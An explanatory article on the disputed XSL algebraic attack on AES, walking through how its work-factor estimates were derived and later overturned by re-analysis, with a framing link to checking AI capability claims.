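# Independent re-analysis of disputed difficulty estimates, from the XSL attack on AES to AI capability claims

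## Work factors, the AES dispute and the question it raises for AI

Independent re-analysis is when someone checks an estimate that another person or organisation published. *Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers with Overdefined Systems of Equations* (Courtois and Pieprzyk, 2002) proposed a new way to attack the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind much of the world's secure communication. The method, called Extended Sparse Linearization (XSL), describes the cipher as a large system of equations and tries to solve it for the secret key. Nobody ever ran the attack on AES or could have done so, and the dispute was over how many steps it would take. Some estimates were low enough to count as a break of AES. Between 2002 and 2009, other cryptographers recounted the equations behind the estimates and found that the attack, as published, would take far more steps.

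### Keys, exhaustive search and work factors

A block cipher uses a key, which is a string of bits, to turn one fixed-length string of bits, called a block, into another. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, meaning that each key selects one reversible way of pairing every possible input with an output. AES works on 128-bit blocks and allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits; the version with 128-bit keys is called AES-128. NIST picked the design, Rijndael, from an open competition in 2000. Everything about it except the key is public. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), also published by NIST, lists web browsers, Wi-Fi and bank cards among its uses.

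An attacker who has a message or two in both plain and encrypted form can always find the key by trying every possible key. For AES-128, this exhaustive search takes up to 2^128 encryptions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The work factor of an attack is the estimated number of basic operations it needs, usually written as a power of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles the work. To compare an attack with exhaustive search, both must be measured in the same unit, which according to Mouha is usually the time of a single AES encryption. Papers on attacks also state how much memory and how many pairs of plain and encrypted blocks the attacker needs. Work factors apply to the cipher's mathematics, but careless software can leak a key through its timing, and an attacker may then need only minutes.

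Exhaustive search works against any cipher with 128-bit keys, however good its design, so cryptographers use its work factor, 2^128, as the threshold for a break. An attack that needs appreciably less work must exploit something particular to AES, and it counts as a break even if no one will ever carry it out.

Whether a cipher counts as broken can depend on the unit used to measure work. In Mouha's survey, the best attacks on the full AES-128 against a single secret key have work factors of about 2^126. These "biclique" attacks still run through all the keys, but they repeat only part of the encryption for each. Someone who counts elementary operations instead of whole encryptions would not regard them as lowering the strength of AES. The survey covers only published attacks, a limit that matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have announced, on 5 December 2026, that while testing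 unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement does not name the algorithms.

### A break that nobody could carry out

An attack on AES-128 with a work factor of 2^100 would be about 270 million times faster than exhaustive search. A machine that performed a trillion encryptions a second would still need about 40 billion years to complete it, and a million such machines would need 40,000 years, so the attack would not put any encrypted message at risk.

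Cryptographers would still care. A figure of 2^100 for AES was in fact circulating when Schneier (2002) explained the dispute to a wider readership in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He attributed much of the confusion to two meanings of "attack". Engineers mean something practical, or something that might become practical in a few years, while cryptographers mean anything faster than trying every key. The cryptographers' standard matters because attacks improve. Schneier feared that refinements might bring the figure down to around 2^80, which he thought would start to be dangerous in about ten years.

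An attack that takes 2^100 steps cannot be run, so its flaws cannot be exposed by running it. Researchers can try it on a cut-down cipher with fewer rounds or smaller blocks, as Courtois and Pieprzyk did with a toy cipher. But Schneier points out that such results may not scale up, and that some attacks have flaws that only a full trial reveals. He saw only one option: "We have to wait until others go over the same work." That work is a calculation on paper that uses the number of equations and unknowns to estimate how much computation is needed to solve them.

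A checker can re-derive an estimate by computing it again from its stated inputs and assumptions, or re-measure by running the system or experiment again. Re-derivation can expose a miscount or a bad assumption, but it will reproduce any fault in an input that the checker takes on trust. Re-measurement can show that a result does not recur without showing which step of the reasoning was wrong. Only re-derivation was ever possible for full-size AES.

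Claims about AI systems raise the same kind of question. A capability claim states that an AI system can do a certain task, often with a figure for how hard the task is or how much computation it took. Computation is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. This is a measure of total computation, not speed. Outsiders often dispute these figures. They can re-derive a computation estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time, or re-measure the system's performance by giving it the same tasks again. Most of the progress in the AES dispute came from re-derivation. Whether it can be as useful in disputes about AI depends on why it was effective against XSL, and explaining that requires a description of AES as a system of equations.

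### AES as a system of equations

AES encrypts a block by repeating a short sequence of steps called a round. AES-128 has 10 rounds, and the versions with longer keys have 12 and 14. The block is 16 bytes arranged in a four-by-four grid. Each round first replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, the S-box. It then shifts the rows of the grid by different distances, mixes the four bytes within each column, and adds a round key, which a separate procedure derives from the main key. The last round skips the column mixing.

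The shifting, mixing and key addition are all linear, meaning that each output bit is a sum of certain input bits, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. If the whole cipher were linear, an attacker could write the output as linear equations in the key bits and solve them almost at once with school algebra. The S-box prevents this because it is nonlinear. It is the only nonlinear operation in the cipher, as Cid, Murphy and Robshaw stress in *Computational and Algebraic Aspects of the Advanced Encryption Standard*.

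Its table has a simple rule behind it. The 256 possible bytes form a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without ever leaving the 256 values. The S-box takes a byte to its inverse in this field, the value that multiplies with it to give 1, and sends zero to zero. It then rearranges the result with a fixed linear map on the eight bits and adds a constant. If *w* is the byte going in and *x* its inverse, the nonlinear part of the step comes down to

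*xw* = 1.

This equation is quadratic, since it multiplies two unknowns. An AES-128 encryption contains 160 of these inversions, 16 in each of 10 rounds, and everything between them is linear.

One awkwardness remains for anyone who wants to write all this down compactly. Inversion is simple in the field of 256 elements but complicated as a statement about single bits. The linear map inside the S-box is the other way round. Murphy and Robshaw (2002), in *Essential Algebraic Structure within the AES*, removed the clash by placing AES inside a larger cipher, the Big Encryption System or BES. Where AES holds a byte *a*, BES holds eight bytes:

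*a*, *a*^2, *a*^4, *a*^8, *a*^16, *a*^32, *a*^64, *a*^128.

Each of the eight powers is the square of the one before, and squaring the last gives *a* again. The device works because (*a* + *b*)^2 equals *a*^2 + *b*^2 in this field, as the middle term cancels. So any linear map on the bits of *a* is a weighted sum of these powers. With all eight available, the troublesome map becomes ordinary multiplication by a matrix. Inversion causes no difficulty either, since the inverse of a square is the square of the inverse.

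A BES block therefore has 128 bytes where an AES block has 16, and a BES round consists of inversion, multiplication by one matrix and addition of a key, all within the field of 256 elements. AES is equivalent to BES restricted to messages and keys whose bytes form proper chains of squares, so solving the BES equations for such a message would reveal an AES key.

Murphy and Robshaw count 5,248 equations for one AES-128 encryption written in this way, of which 1,408 are linear and 3,840 are quadratic. Each quadratic equation is very short and sets one byte equal to either the inverse or the square of another. There are 3,968 unknowns, 2,560 for the intermediate values and 1,408 for the round keys, and the procedure that derives the round keys supplies further equations. The description assumes that the cipher never has to invert a zero, which is true of about 53% of encryptions. In the rest,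 only a few equations are wrong.

Having more equations than unknowns would help the attacker if the equations were linear. For quadratic equations, Courtois, Klimov and colleagues note in *Efficient Algorithms for Solving Overdefined Systems of Multivariate Polynomial Equations* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that solves every such system efficiently. Particular systems can still be easy, and the equations of AES are so short and regular that it was reasonable to ask whether they might be among them. The same paper by Murphy and Robshaw remarks that XSL, if it worked as described, would solve the BES equations with the work of about 2^100 encryptions, but warns in the next sentence that the count of equations behind XSL seemed inaccurate.

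### Linearization and the equations that do not count

Linearization is the simplest way to attack a quadratic system. One treats each product of variables as a new variable in its own right and solves what is left by linear algebra. Take three equations in ordinary numbers:

*xy* + *x* + *y* = 11
*xy* − *x* + *y* = 7
*xy* + *x* − *y* = 5

Replacing *xy* with *z* gives three linear equations in three unknowns, *x*, *y* and *z*. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2*x* = 4, so *x* = 2. Subtracting the third from the first gives 2*y* = 6, so *y* = 3. Then *z* must be 6, which equals *xy* = 2 × 3.

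If the third equation is instead 2*xy* + 2*y* = 18, there are still three equations, and *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 still satisfy them, but the third is now the sum of the first two. Linear algebra still yields *x* = 2, but beyond that it yields only *z* + *y* = 9, which is satisfied by *y* = 3 and *z* = 6 and also by *y* = 4 and *z* = 5. Choosing between them requires using the fact that *z* stands for *xy*. That is easy here, but with thousands of unknowns it amounts to solving the original problem. Equations are linearly independent when none of them follows from the others by addition and scaling, and only independent equations help. According to Cid and colleagues, linearization needs about as many linearly independent equations as there are different terms in the system.

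Most systems have too few equations to be solved by linearization. The standard remedy, extended linearization (XL), dates from 2000, and *Solving systems of polynomial equations via Macaulay matrices* (Nakamura, 2025) still describes it as an active area of research. XL multiplies the equations by variables or products of variables to produce more equations. This also creates new terms, so the method works only if the number of independent equations grows faster than the number of terms.

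A small example from *BOSPHORUS* (2018), a paper on software for solving such systems, makes the danger visible. Here the variables are bits, so that 1 + 1 = 0 and the square of a variable is the variable itself. With the variables renamed, the two starting equations are *pq* + *p* + 1 = 0 and *qr* + *r* = 0. Multiplying each by 1, *p*, *q* and *r* gives eight:

| Multiplier | From the first equation | From the second equation |
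|---|---|---|
| 1 | *pq* + *p* + 1 = 0 | *qr* + *r* = 0 |
| *p* | *pq* = 0 | *pqr* + *pr* = 0 |
| *q* | *q* = 0 | 0 = 0 |
| *r* | *pqr* + *pr* + *r* = 0 | *qr* + *r* = 0 |

Seven different terms occur in the table, apart from the constant: *p*, *q*, *r*, *pq*, *pr*, *qr* and *pqr*. The eight equations outnumber these terms, but one has become 0 = 0 and another repeats an equation already there, which leaves only six. Those six happen to be enough to find *p* = 1, *q* = 0 and *r* = 0, though not to fix every term. In a large system a shortfall can leave the key undetermined, and nobody can write out all the equations to check by eye, so one has to estimate how many are independent.

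The work factor depends directly on that estimate. According to *Remarks on the Security of the AES and the XSL Technique* (Murphy and Robshaw, 2002), the 2^100 figure is based on plain Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of *n*^3 operations for a system with *n* equations and *n* terms. If there are too few independent equations, the attacker must multiply by larger products, which increases *n* and therefore the number of operations. The BES system for a single encryption starts with only 5,248 equations for 7,808 terms. Courtois and Pieprzyk designed XSL to close such gaps with less computation than XL, by multiplying only by selected terms.

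## How the XSL work factors were estimated

Every published work factor for XSL comes from the same kind of calculation. Courtois and Pieprzyk write the cipher as quadratic equations and multiply them by selected terms to produce many more. They then estimate how many equations and different terms this would give, since linearization needs about as many independent equations as terms. A whole number *P* sets how far the multiplication goes. They take the smallest *P* at which the equations seem to suffice, and the work factor is the estimated amount of computation needed to solve a linear system of that size. The smallest such system in the dispute would have had about 92 billion terms.

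XSL exists in two versions, and an estimate of its work factor is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from. Courtois and Pieprzyk posted the "eprint" version to a preprint server in April 2002. It describes two attacks. The first uses the key schedule, the procedure that derives the round keys from the main key, and can work from a single pair of plain and encrypted blocks. The second ignores the key schedule and suits more ciphers, but it needs as many pairs as there are round keys. The "compact" version appeared at the Asiacrypt conference later that year. It counts terms differently and works out only the attack that ignores the key schedule.

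### Twenty-four equations for each S-box

Written out in bits, the S-box equation *xw* = 1, in which *x* is the inverse of the input byte *w*, becomes eight equations, one for each bit of the product, and they contain only products of a bit of *w* with a bit of *x*. Those eight are easy to see. Courtois and Pieprzyk point out that there are sixteen more. Multiplying both sides of *xw* = 1 by *w* gives

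*xw*^2 = *w*.

Squaring is linear on the bits of a byte, so this is also quadratic in the bits and gives eight more equations. Swapping *x* and *w* gives another eight.

The 24 equations involve only 81 terms: the constant 1, the eight bits of *w*, the eight bits of *x*, and the 64 products of a bit of *w* and a bit of *x*. An S-box picked at random would probably satisfy no quadratic equations, because each equation would have to hold for all 256 inputs and there are only 137 possible terms. The AES S-box satisfies so many because its designers built it from inversion, which they chose for its resistance to older kinds of attack.

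One of the 24 equations fails when *w* is zero. An attacker who needs only one or two encryptions can assume that *w* is never zero and repeat the attack a few times if it is. With many encryptions that assumption is too risky, so Courtois and Pieprzyk use 23 equations per S-box.

The description of AES meant to use as few unknowns as possible also allows products of two input bits or two output bits. Each S-box then satisfies 40 equations. AES-128 uses the S-box 160 times in encryption and 40 times in the key schedule, and 200 × 40 gives 8,000 quadratic equations. The system has 1,600 unknowns, of which 1,152 are bits of the intermediate blocks and 448 are bits of the round keys, and solving it reveals the key.

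The system has five equations for every unknown, but its 1,600 unknowns can form nearly 1.3 million different pairwise products, and linearization has to treat each one that occurs as a separate unknown. Courtois and Pieprzyk estimate that XL, the older method that multiplies the equations by every available product, would need about 2^330 operations here, far more than trying every key.

XSL therefore starts from a different set of equations, with more unknowns and fewer terms. It keeps the input and output bits of every S-box as separate unknowns, goes back to the 23 or 24 equations in 81 terms, and adds the linear equations that connect one S-box to the next. Each S-box equation then contains only that S-box's own bits, and XSL exploits this sparsity.

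### Multiplying and counting

Lim and Khoo, in *Analysis of XSL Applied to BES*, restate the eprint counts more clearly than the original. Each new equation is built from *P* different S-boxes. One of these, the active S-box, contributes one of its equations, and each of the other *P* − 1, the passive S-boxes, contributes a single term by which that equation is multiplied. Every term in the result is a product of one term from each of the *P* S-boxes, so the list of possible terms stays limited, which it would not if the equation were multiplied by arbitrary terms. The linear equations are likewise multiplied by one term from each of *P* − 1 S-boxes.

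Let *S* be the number of S-boxes, *t* the number of terms in the equations of one S-box, and C(*S*, *P*) the number of ways to choose *P* S-boxes out of *S*. The total number of terms is

*T* = *t*^*P* × C(*S*, *P*).

Counting the equations takes more care, because some are bound to repeat others. Suppose that *f* = 0 is an equation of one S-box and *g* = 0 an equation of another. Multiplying *f* by each term of *g* and adding up the results gives *fg* = 0, and so does multiplying *g* by each term of *f*. One relation has turned up twice. Courtois and Pieprzyk noticed this overlap in the eprint version and subtracted it. If each S-box has *r* equations, these can express *r* of its *t* terms through the remaining *t* − *r*. Within a group of *P* S-boxes, (*t* − *r*)^*P* products then stay undetermined out of *t*^*P*, so the number of useful equations from the S-boxes is

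*R* = (*t*^*P* − (*t* − *r*)^*P*) × C(*S*, *P*).

The linear equations have to settle the rest. If there are *L* of them, they contribute

*R*′ = *L* × (*t* − *r*)^(*P* − 1) × C(*S*, *P* − 1).

This last formula has no deduction for overlaps among the linear equations themselves, an omission that Lim and Khoo later criticised.

The method should work once *R* + *R*′ reaches *T*. Raising *P* helps because *R*′ grows relative to the number of products that the S-box equations leave undetermined. It also makes the whole system far larger, so the estimate depends on the smallest *P* that works.

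For AES-128, the eprint version's counting method gives *S* = 201 and *L* = 1,664. It uses what Courtois and Pieprzyk call artificial S-boxes to hold certain key bits, which Cid and Leurent find cumbersome in *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm*. With *t* = 81 and *r* = 24, the smallest sufficient value is *P* = 7. Lim and Khoo get 4.95 × 10^25 equations from the S-boxes and 4.85 × 10^24 from the linear part, against 5.41 × 10^25 terms. The equations outnumber the terms by less than half of one percent, so an overcount of one percent would reverse the conclusion that *P* = 7 suffices.

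The last part of the estimate is the work needed for linear algebra. Solving a system with *T* terms takes about *T*^ω operations, where the exponent ω is 3 for plain Gaussian elimination and lower for some other methods. Courtois and Pieprzyk use ω = 2.376, from a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990, though they describe this exponent as fairly theoretical. For AES-128, it gives about 2^203 operations, while ω = 3 gives about 2^256. Both are far more than the 2^128 trials needed to test every 128-bit key.

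### Filling a shortfall with the T′ method

Courtois and Pieprzyk thought XSL could work even if it generated fewer equations than terms. They proposed a final step, the T′ method, to supply the last missing equations without creating new terms.

The attacker chooses a variable, *x*₁, and counts how many of the *T* existing terms give another existing term when multiplied by *x*₁. Call this number *T*′. Any term that already contains *x*₁ qualifies, because the variables are bits and *x*₁ times *x*₁ is just *x*₁. If there are more than *T* − *T*′ independent equations, the attacker can eliminate all the other terms and still have a few equations left that contain only qualifying terms. Multiplying these by *x*₁ may produce new equations in the existing terms. The attacker then rewrites the new equations so that they can be multiplied by a second variable, *x*₂, and continues alternating between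 the two variables.

Courtois and Pieprzyk show this on a system with five variables, 16 terms (counting the constant) and 8 independent equations. For each variable, 10 of the 16 terms qualify. Multiplying by *x*₁ raises the number of independent equations from 8 to 10, multiplying by *x*₂ raises it to 13, and two more rounds raise it to 14 and then 15, which is enough to solve the system. They expected the number of new equations to grow exponentially in general, and conjectured that three variables would always be enough. They based this on the example, some computer simulations and a heuristic argument. The cryptographer Don Coppersmith soon doubted that the method would work in general.

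Even if the *T*′ method always worked, it could supply only a small fraction of the equations needed. In the compact attack on AES-256, *T* is about 2^125 and *T*′ about 2^114, so the attacker must already have all but about one in 2,000 of the equations. For the eprint version, Lim and Khoo put the requirement at 99.4% of the equations needed. They add that the *T*′ method cannot be applied to BES. The low figures for AES-128, which come from the BES equations, therefore depended on the main count alone.

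### What the two versions gave

The compact version removes the S-box equations from the list before any multiplication starts. For each S-box it selects *t* − *r* terms as a basis and expresses everything else, including the single bits, through those. Substituting these expressions into the linear equations turns them into quadratic ones, and only these get multiplied, by basis terms from *P* − 1 other S-boxes. Courtois and Pieprzyk estimate the number of terms as

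*T* ≈ (*t* − *r*)^*P* × C(*S*, *P*),

and, setting the number of equations against *T* − *T*′, arrive at a condition for *P*:

*P* ≥ (*t* − *r*) / (*s* + *t*′/*S*).

Here *s* is the number of input bits of an S-box, 8 for AES, and *t*′ is the number of basis terms of one S-box that the T′ method can use, 9 for AES. Because *S* is in the thousands, *t*′/*S* is negligible. For AES, the condition therefore requires *P* to be at least about 58/8, or 7.25, so the smallest possible value is 8.

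The table lists the estimates from both versions. All of them use the exponent 2.376 and count linear algebra operations, not encryptions. Lim and Khoo recomputed the eprint figures for AES from the formulas above. The numbers of terms are rounded, but the work factors were calculated from the unrounded numbers.

| Version and cipher | *P* | Terms | Work factor | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
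| eprint, AES-128 | 7 | 2^85 | 2^203 | 2^128 |
| eprint, AES-192 | 7 | 2^93 | 2^221 | 2^192 |
| eprint, AES-256 | 7 | 2^95 | 2^225 | 2^256 |
| compact, AES-256 | 8 | 2^125 | 2^298 | 2^256 |
| compact, Serpent with 256-bit keys | 5 | 2^88 | 2^210 | 2^256 |
| eprint counts applied to BES-128 | 3 | 2^36 | 2^87 | 2^128 |

In the eprint rows, the work factor rises only from 2^203 to 2^225 as the key grows from 128 to 256 bits, while exhaustive search becomes 2^128 times harder. The eprint attack would therefore break only AES-256. Murphy and Robshaw quote a higher figure from the eprint paper, 2^230 steps, which would also break only AES-256. Either way, the break depends on the optimistic value of the exponent ω. With ω = 3, the 2^95 terms for AES-256 would require about 2^284 operations, and no reasonable conversion into encryptions would bring that below 2^256.

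The compact attack does much worse on the same cipher mainly because it ignores the key schedule. AES-256 has 15 round keys. An attacker who treats them as unrelated needs 15 known pairs of blocks to determine them all, and must write equations for all 15 encryptions at once. That makes 3,360 S-boxes instead of the 501 in the eprint count. Cid and Leurent later added the key schedule to the compact version for AES-128, corrected some of the counts, and got *P* = 9 and a work factor of 2^238, which is still far above exhaustive search.

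In the abstract of the paper that the conference reviewed, Courtois and Pieprzyk say that the attack described there always takes more work than exhaustive search on Rijndael, the cipher that became AES. They thought it might "marginally" break Serpent, the runner-up in the AES competition. Serpent's S-boxes take only four bits, and any S-box that small satisfies at least 21 quadratic equations, whatever its design. The estimate for 256-bit keys is 2^210 with a matrix multiplication exponent of 2.376, and 2^245 with the exponent of Strassen's method, which is older and more practical.

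### One count behind 2^100 and 2^87

The estimates that caused alarm were for AES-128, and they relied on equations from outside the original method. Courtois and Pieprzyk had written their equations in single bits, whereas Murphy and Robshaw's equations for BES use whole bytes and are much shorter. BES represents each AES byte by eight powers, so an S-box becomes eight inversions, one for each power. It still has 24 equations, but they involve only 41 terms: the constant, eight input bytes, eight output bytes, their sixteen squares, and the eight products that inversion sets equal to 1.

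The required *P* increases with *t* − *r*, the number of terms that an S-box's own equations leave undetermined. That number falls from 57 to 17, which lowers the smallest sufficient *P* from 7 to 3. In a note of October 2002, Murphy and Robshaw counted 33,665,088 equations for 33,788,100 terms at *P* = 2, which is slightly too few equations. At *P* = 3 they counted roughly 95 billion equations for 92 billion terms, which is enough, but they took the surplus as a sign of miscounting because independent equations can never outnumber the terms.

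The number of terms at *P* = 3 is easy to check. There are 1,333,300 ways to choose three S-boxes out of 201, and 41^3 = 68,921 products for each choice, which gives about 9.2 × 10^10 terms, or 2^36 in round numbers. Gaussian elimination with exponent 3 then takes

(2^36)^3 = 2^108

operations. Each of these is an addition or multiplication in the field of 256 elements. To convert the total into encryptions, Murphy and Robshaw put one AES encryption, very roughly, at 2^8 field operations including the key setup. Dividing 2^108 by 2^8 leaves 2^100 encryptions.

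Courtois and Pieprzyk start from the same number of terms and apply the exponent 2.376, which gives 2^87 field operations, or 2^79 encryptions at the same conversion rate. (The number of terms, 9.2 × 10^10, is about 2^36.4. Rounding it down to 2^36 first would give only 2^85.5 field operations.)

| Unit | Exponent 3 | Exponent 2.376 |
|---|---|---|
| Field operations | 2^108 | 2^87 |
| AES encryptions | 2^100 | 2^79 |

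The two famous figures for breaking AES with XSL, 2^100 and 2^87, are in opposite corners of this table. Both describe the same attack and rest on the same count of equations and terms, but they use different units and assume different exponents for the running time of linear algebra. A reader could easily have mistaken the drop from 2^100 to 2^87 for an improvement in the attack by a factor of several thousand. In the same unit the gap is wider, a factor of about 2^21, and all of it comes from the exponent.

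Murphy and Robshaw regarded an exponent of 2.376 as probably unrealistic, and Cid and Leurent call it highly optimistic. But Murphy and Robshaw also noted that nearly all the coefficients in the system would be zero, and that methods designed for such sparse systems might do better than plain elimination. An exponent of 3 therefore does not give a safe lower limit on the work either. Murphy and Robshaw considered the exponent less important than whether XSL produces enough independent equations.

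The figures are also hard to attribute. The counting formulas came from Courtois and Pieprzyk and the equations from Murphy and Robshaw. Murphy and Robshaw attribute the 2^87 figure to Courtois and Pieprzyk, but in a note on the eprint page, Courtois and Pieprzyk attribute both figures to a simple adaptation of their method "proposed by Murphy and Robshaw". Yet Murphy and Robshaw had never vouched for the attack. In the October note, they called their sentence about 2^100 "in effect, the source of the AES speculation" and asked that nobody use it without the warning that followed it.

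### What Courtois and Pieprzyk left uncertain

Courtois and Pieprzyk acknowledge that their estimates are provisional. In the abstract of the compact version, they say that the exact complexity of such attacks "is not known due to the redundant equations". They state that their derivation of the condition for *P* assumes that all the equations are linearly independent, and they describe having enough equations by this count as a necessary condition that is "probably not sufficient". They introduce the 2^87 figure as an early estimate that would apply if the attack worked as well as expected.

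Their boldest claim was that the work XSL requires might grow less than exponentially with the number of rounds. Designers usually add rounds to a cipher for safety, because each one multiplies the work of the standard statistical attacks. XSL instead uses equations that always hold, and extra rounds only add more of the same kind. If *P* stayed constant, the work would grow only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, and adding rounds would be a weak defence. But in their early simulations the attack worked for many rounds and then failed. They concluded that *P* would probably have to rise with the number of rounds, though only slowly, and argued that even this would be an important advance over exponential growth.

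Increasing *P* raises the work factors sharply, because each added unit multiplies the number of terms by thousands. In the compact version, Courtois and Pieprzyk warn that an increase of 1 or 2 would make the attack on Serpent slower than exhaustive search. On the eprint page, they give the margin as 2 for Rijndael and 4 for Serpent. The formulas are consistent with the Rijndael margin. For AES-256, moving from *P* = 7 to *P* = 8 raises the eprint estimate from 2^225 to about 2^254, which is barely faster than exhaustive search, and *P* = 9 raises it to about 2^283. The margin is even smaller for the BES-128 estimate of 2^100 encryptions. At *P* = 4, the same formula gives about 2^47 terms, and with exponent 3 the work is about 2^134 encryptions, more than trying every key.

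## How later analyses overturned the estimates

Doubts about the count of independent equations behind the XSL estimates arose almost at once. Courtois and Pieprzyk submitted their paper to the preprint server on 11 April 2002. By 30 April, Don Coppersmith of IBM had written privately to Murphy and Robshaw, who cite his message as the basis for their warning next to the 2^100 figure. Over the next seven years, several groups worked out where the count went wrong. They studied different versions of XSL and different ways of writing AES as equations, so each analysis overturned only some of the figures.

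### Equations counted twice

Coppersmith made his objection public in September 2002, on a discussion forum that NIST ran for AES. Schneier (2002), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, October 15, 2002*, then printed it as a reader's letter. It concerns the *T*′ method, the final step meant to supply missing equations. In the eprint version, the number of terms that the attacker can multiply by a variable *x*₁ without creating new ones is

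*T*′ = *t*′ × *t*^(*P* − 1) × C(*S* − 1, *P* − 1),

where *t*′ is the number of such terms within a single S-box. Coppersmith read Courtois and Pieprzyk as claiming about that many new equations. He pointed out that

*t*′ × (*t*^(*P* − 1) − (*t* − *r*)^(*P* − 1)) × C(*S* − 1, *P* − 1)

of them come from multiplying an S-box equation by a term, and that the main count *R* already includes every equation of that kind.

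Suppose *f* = 0 is an equation of one S-box and *m* is a product of terms from *P* − 1 others. The main list contains *mf* = 0 for every such *m*. If the attacker multiplies one of these equations by *x*₁, and *x*₁*m* is also an allowed product, the result repeats an equation already on the list, the one for *x*₁*m*. With the eprint values for AES (*t* = 81, *r* = 24 and *P* = 7), Coppersmith's two formulas imply that the main count already included about 88% of the supposed gain.

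Coppersmith thought that the XSL method had some merit and deserved investigation, but that it "does not break Rijndael as it stands". His detailed argument does not fully support this conclusion. In the eprint counts for AES that include the key schedule, the equations outnumber the terms at *P* = 7 even without the *T*′ method, and the *T*′ method does not apply to BES at all. He also claimed in his letter that Courtois and Pieprzyk overcounted in general, but he demonstrated this only for *T*′.

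In the same issue, Schneier gave a different reason for doubt: nobody had shown XSL breaking even a simplified version of Rijndael or Serpent. He compared it with differential cryptanalysis, an older statistical attack that broke DES, the predecessor of AES. That attack was also impractical to run against the full cipher, but its inventors had demonstrated it on versions of DES with fewer rounds and on other ciphers, so people believed the extrapolation to full DES.

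Schneier also mentioned the critic T. Moh, who was already in a dispute with Courtois over another matter. Schneier wrote that the dispute affected Moh's motives but did not necessarily invalidate the mathematics. *Analysis of the XSL Attack*, a later survey by Coteanu and Ţîflea, reports that Moh eventually withdrew some of the criticisms.

### More independent equations than terms

In a note of October 2002, Murphy and Robshaw tested the main equation count by applying the formulas for the eprint attack to BES-128. They found that at *P* = 3 the supposedly independent equations outnumbered the terms, which is impossible. The true key satisfies all the XSL equations, so they cannot contradict one another, and the surplus equations must be redundant.

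The note breaks the count into three parts. The third column of figures below recomputes the *P* = 3 case from the same formulas.

| | *P* = 2 | *P* = 3, as printed | *P* = 3, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the S-box equations | 27,979,200 | 85.19 billion | 85.34 billion |
| From the linear equations of the encryption | 4,811,136 | 8.18 billion | 8.18 billion |
| From the linear equations of the key schedule | 874,752 | 2.97 billion | 1.49 billion |
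| All equations | 33,665,088 | 95.18 billion | 95.01 billion |
| Terms | 33,788,100 | 91.94 billion | 91.89 billion |

The printed figures for *P* = 3 contain errors. The three parts add up to 96.34 billion, not the printed 95.18 billion, and the key-schedule entry is twice what the formula gives. These errors don't affect the argument, because the surplus of equations over terms is 3.5% as printed and 3.4% when recomputed. Lim and Khoo later obtained the recomputed values independently.

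At least 3.1 billion of the 95 billion equations must therefore be redundant, and the check cannot show how many more are. The surplus means the attacker has enough equations only if the formula overcounts by less than about 3.4%, and nothing in its derivation guarantees such accuracy. Murphy and Robshaw concluded that the estimates were too inaccurate to support any claim of an attack on AES, but they did not offer a corrected work factor.

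### Why the S-box equations drop out of the compact version

Cid and Leurent went further in 2005 by examining the steps of the XSL algorithm itself. They applied the compact version to the bit equations of AES-128, including the key schedule. They found the algorithm hard to analyse because its published descriptions differed and left room for interpretation, and because even small examples produced systems too large for useful experiments. They used a three-round toy cipher with a four-bit block to illustrate the steps, but derived their results for full AES.

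For each S-box, the compact version uses 57 basis terms, which are the constant 1 and the 56 products of an input bit with an output bit in a different position. Substituting these terms into the linear equations turns AES-128 into a system of 1,600 equations in 11,200 terms, not counting the constant. There are seven times as many terms as equations, so the attacker needs much more information to solve the system.

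It lies in the relations between the 56 products. They are all built from the same eight input bits and eight output bits of one S-box, so they cannot vary freely. For example, if *w*₁ to *w*₈ are the input bits and *x*₁ to *x*₈ the output bits, then

(*x*₁*w*₂) × (*x*₃*w*₄) = (*x*₁*w*₄) × (*x*₃*w*₂).

Other relations use the S-box equations. For example, the product of *x*₁*w*₂ and *x*₁*w*₃ equals *x*₁*w*₂ multiplied by *w*₃, and the attacker can rewrite the single bit *w*₃ in basis terms. Every such relation involves multiplying two terms from the same S-box.

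In the compact version of XSL, Courtois and Pieprzyk limit the number of terms by requiring each one to be a product of basis terms from different S-boxes. The attacker must therefore skip the "neighbouring" S-boxes, whose bits already occur in the equation being multiplied. Each encryption equation of AES-128 has between two and nine of these. As a result, two terms from the same S-box are never multiplied together, and the attacker cannot use the relations between them. Increasing *P* brings more S-boxes into each product but never the same one twice. Cid and Leurent conclude that the method as described cannot solve the system for any value of *P*.

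Without these relations, the equations are much less restrictive than AES itself, and they allow the 56 products of an S-box to take values that no actual input could produce. The true key still satisfies the equations, but they are not enough to identify it. An estimate based only on the numbers of equations and terms would not reveal this.

The conclusion depends on how one reads the original description. Courtois and Pieprzyk wrote that whenever the attack needs a term outside the basis, the attacker should express it using the basis. Cid and Leurent thought this most likely meant substituting after the multiplication step. They acknowledged that the attacker could substitute during the *T*′ step instead, but Courtois and Pieprzyk did not propose this.

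### The natural repair is XL on a larger system

Cid and Leurent analysed the obvious remedy, since the flaw in the description might have been easy to fix. Their modified method, sXL (for "substitute and XL"), drops the ban on using an S-box twice and adds the relations between basis terms to the equations at the start.

A later analysis proved that sXL is equivalent to the older XL method applied to a different system. The attacker forms this new system by replacing each product of an input bit and an output bit with a single new variable. The smallest *P* for which sXL works is the smallest degree at which XL solves the new system, where the degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. For AES-128, the new system has 276,800 equations in 11,200 variables.

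This system has about 25 equations for every variable, compared with five in the most economical bit description of AES. It also has seven times as many variables, which greatly increases the number of possible products. Cid and Leurent used a result on XL that Claus Diem had published in 2004 to find how far the multiplication must go:

| Method | System | Minimum degree for XL alone | Minimum degree with the *T*′ method | Work factor, best case |
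|---|---|---|---|---|
| sXL | 276,800 equations in 11,200 variables | 51 | 20 | 2^492 |
| XL | 8,000 equations in 1,600 variables | 44 | 29 | 2^488 |

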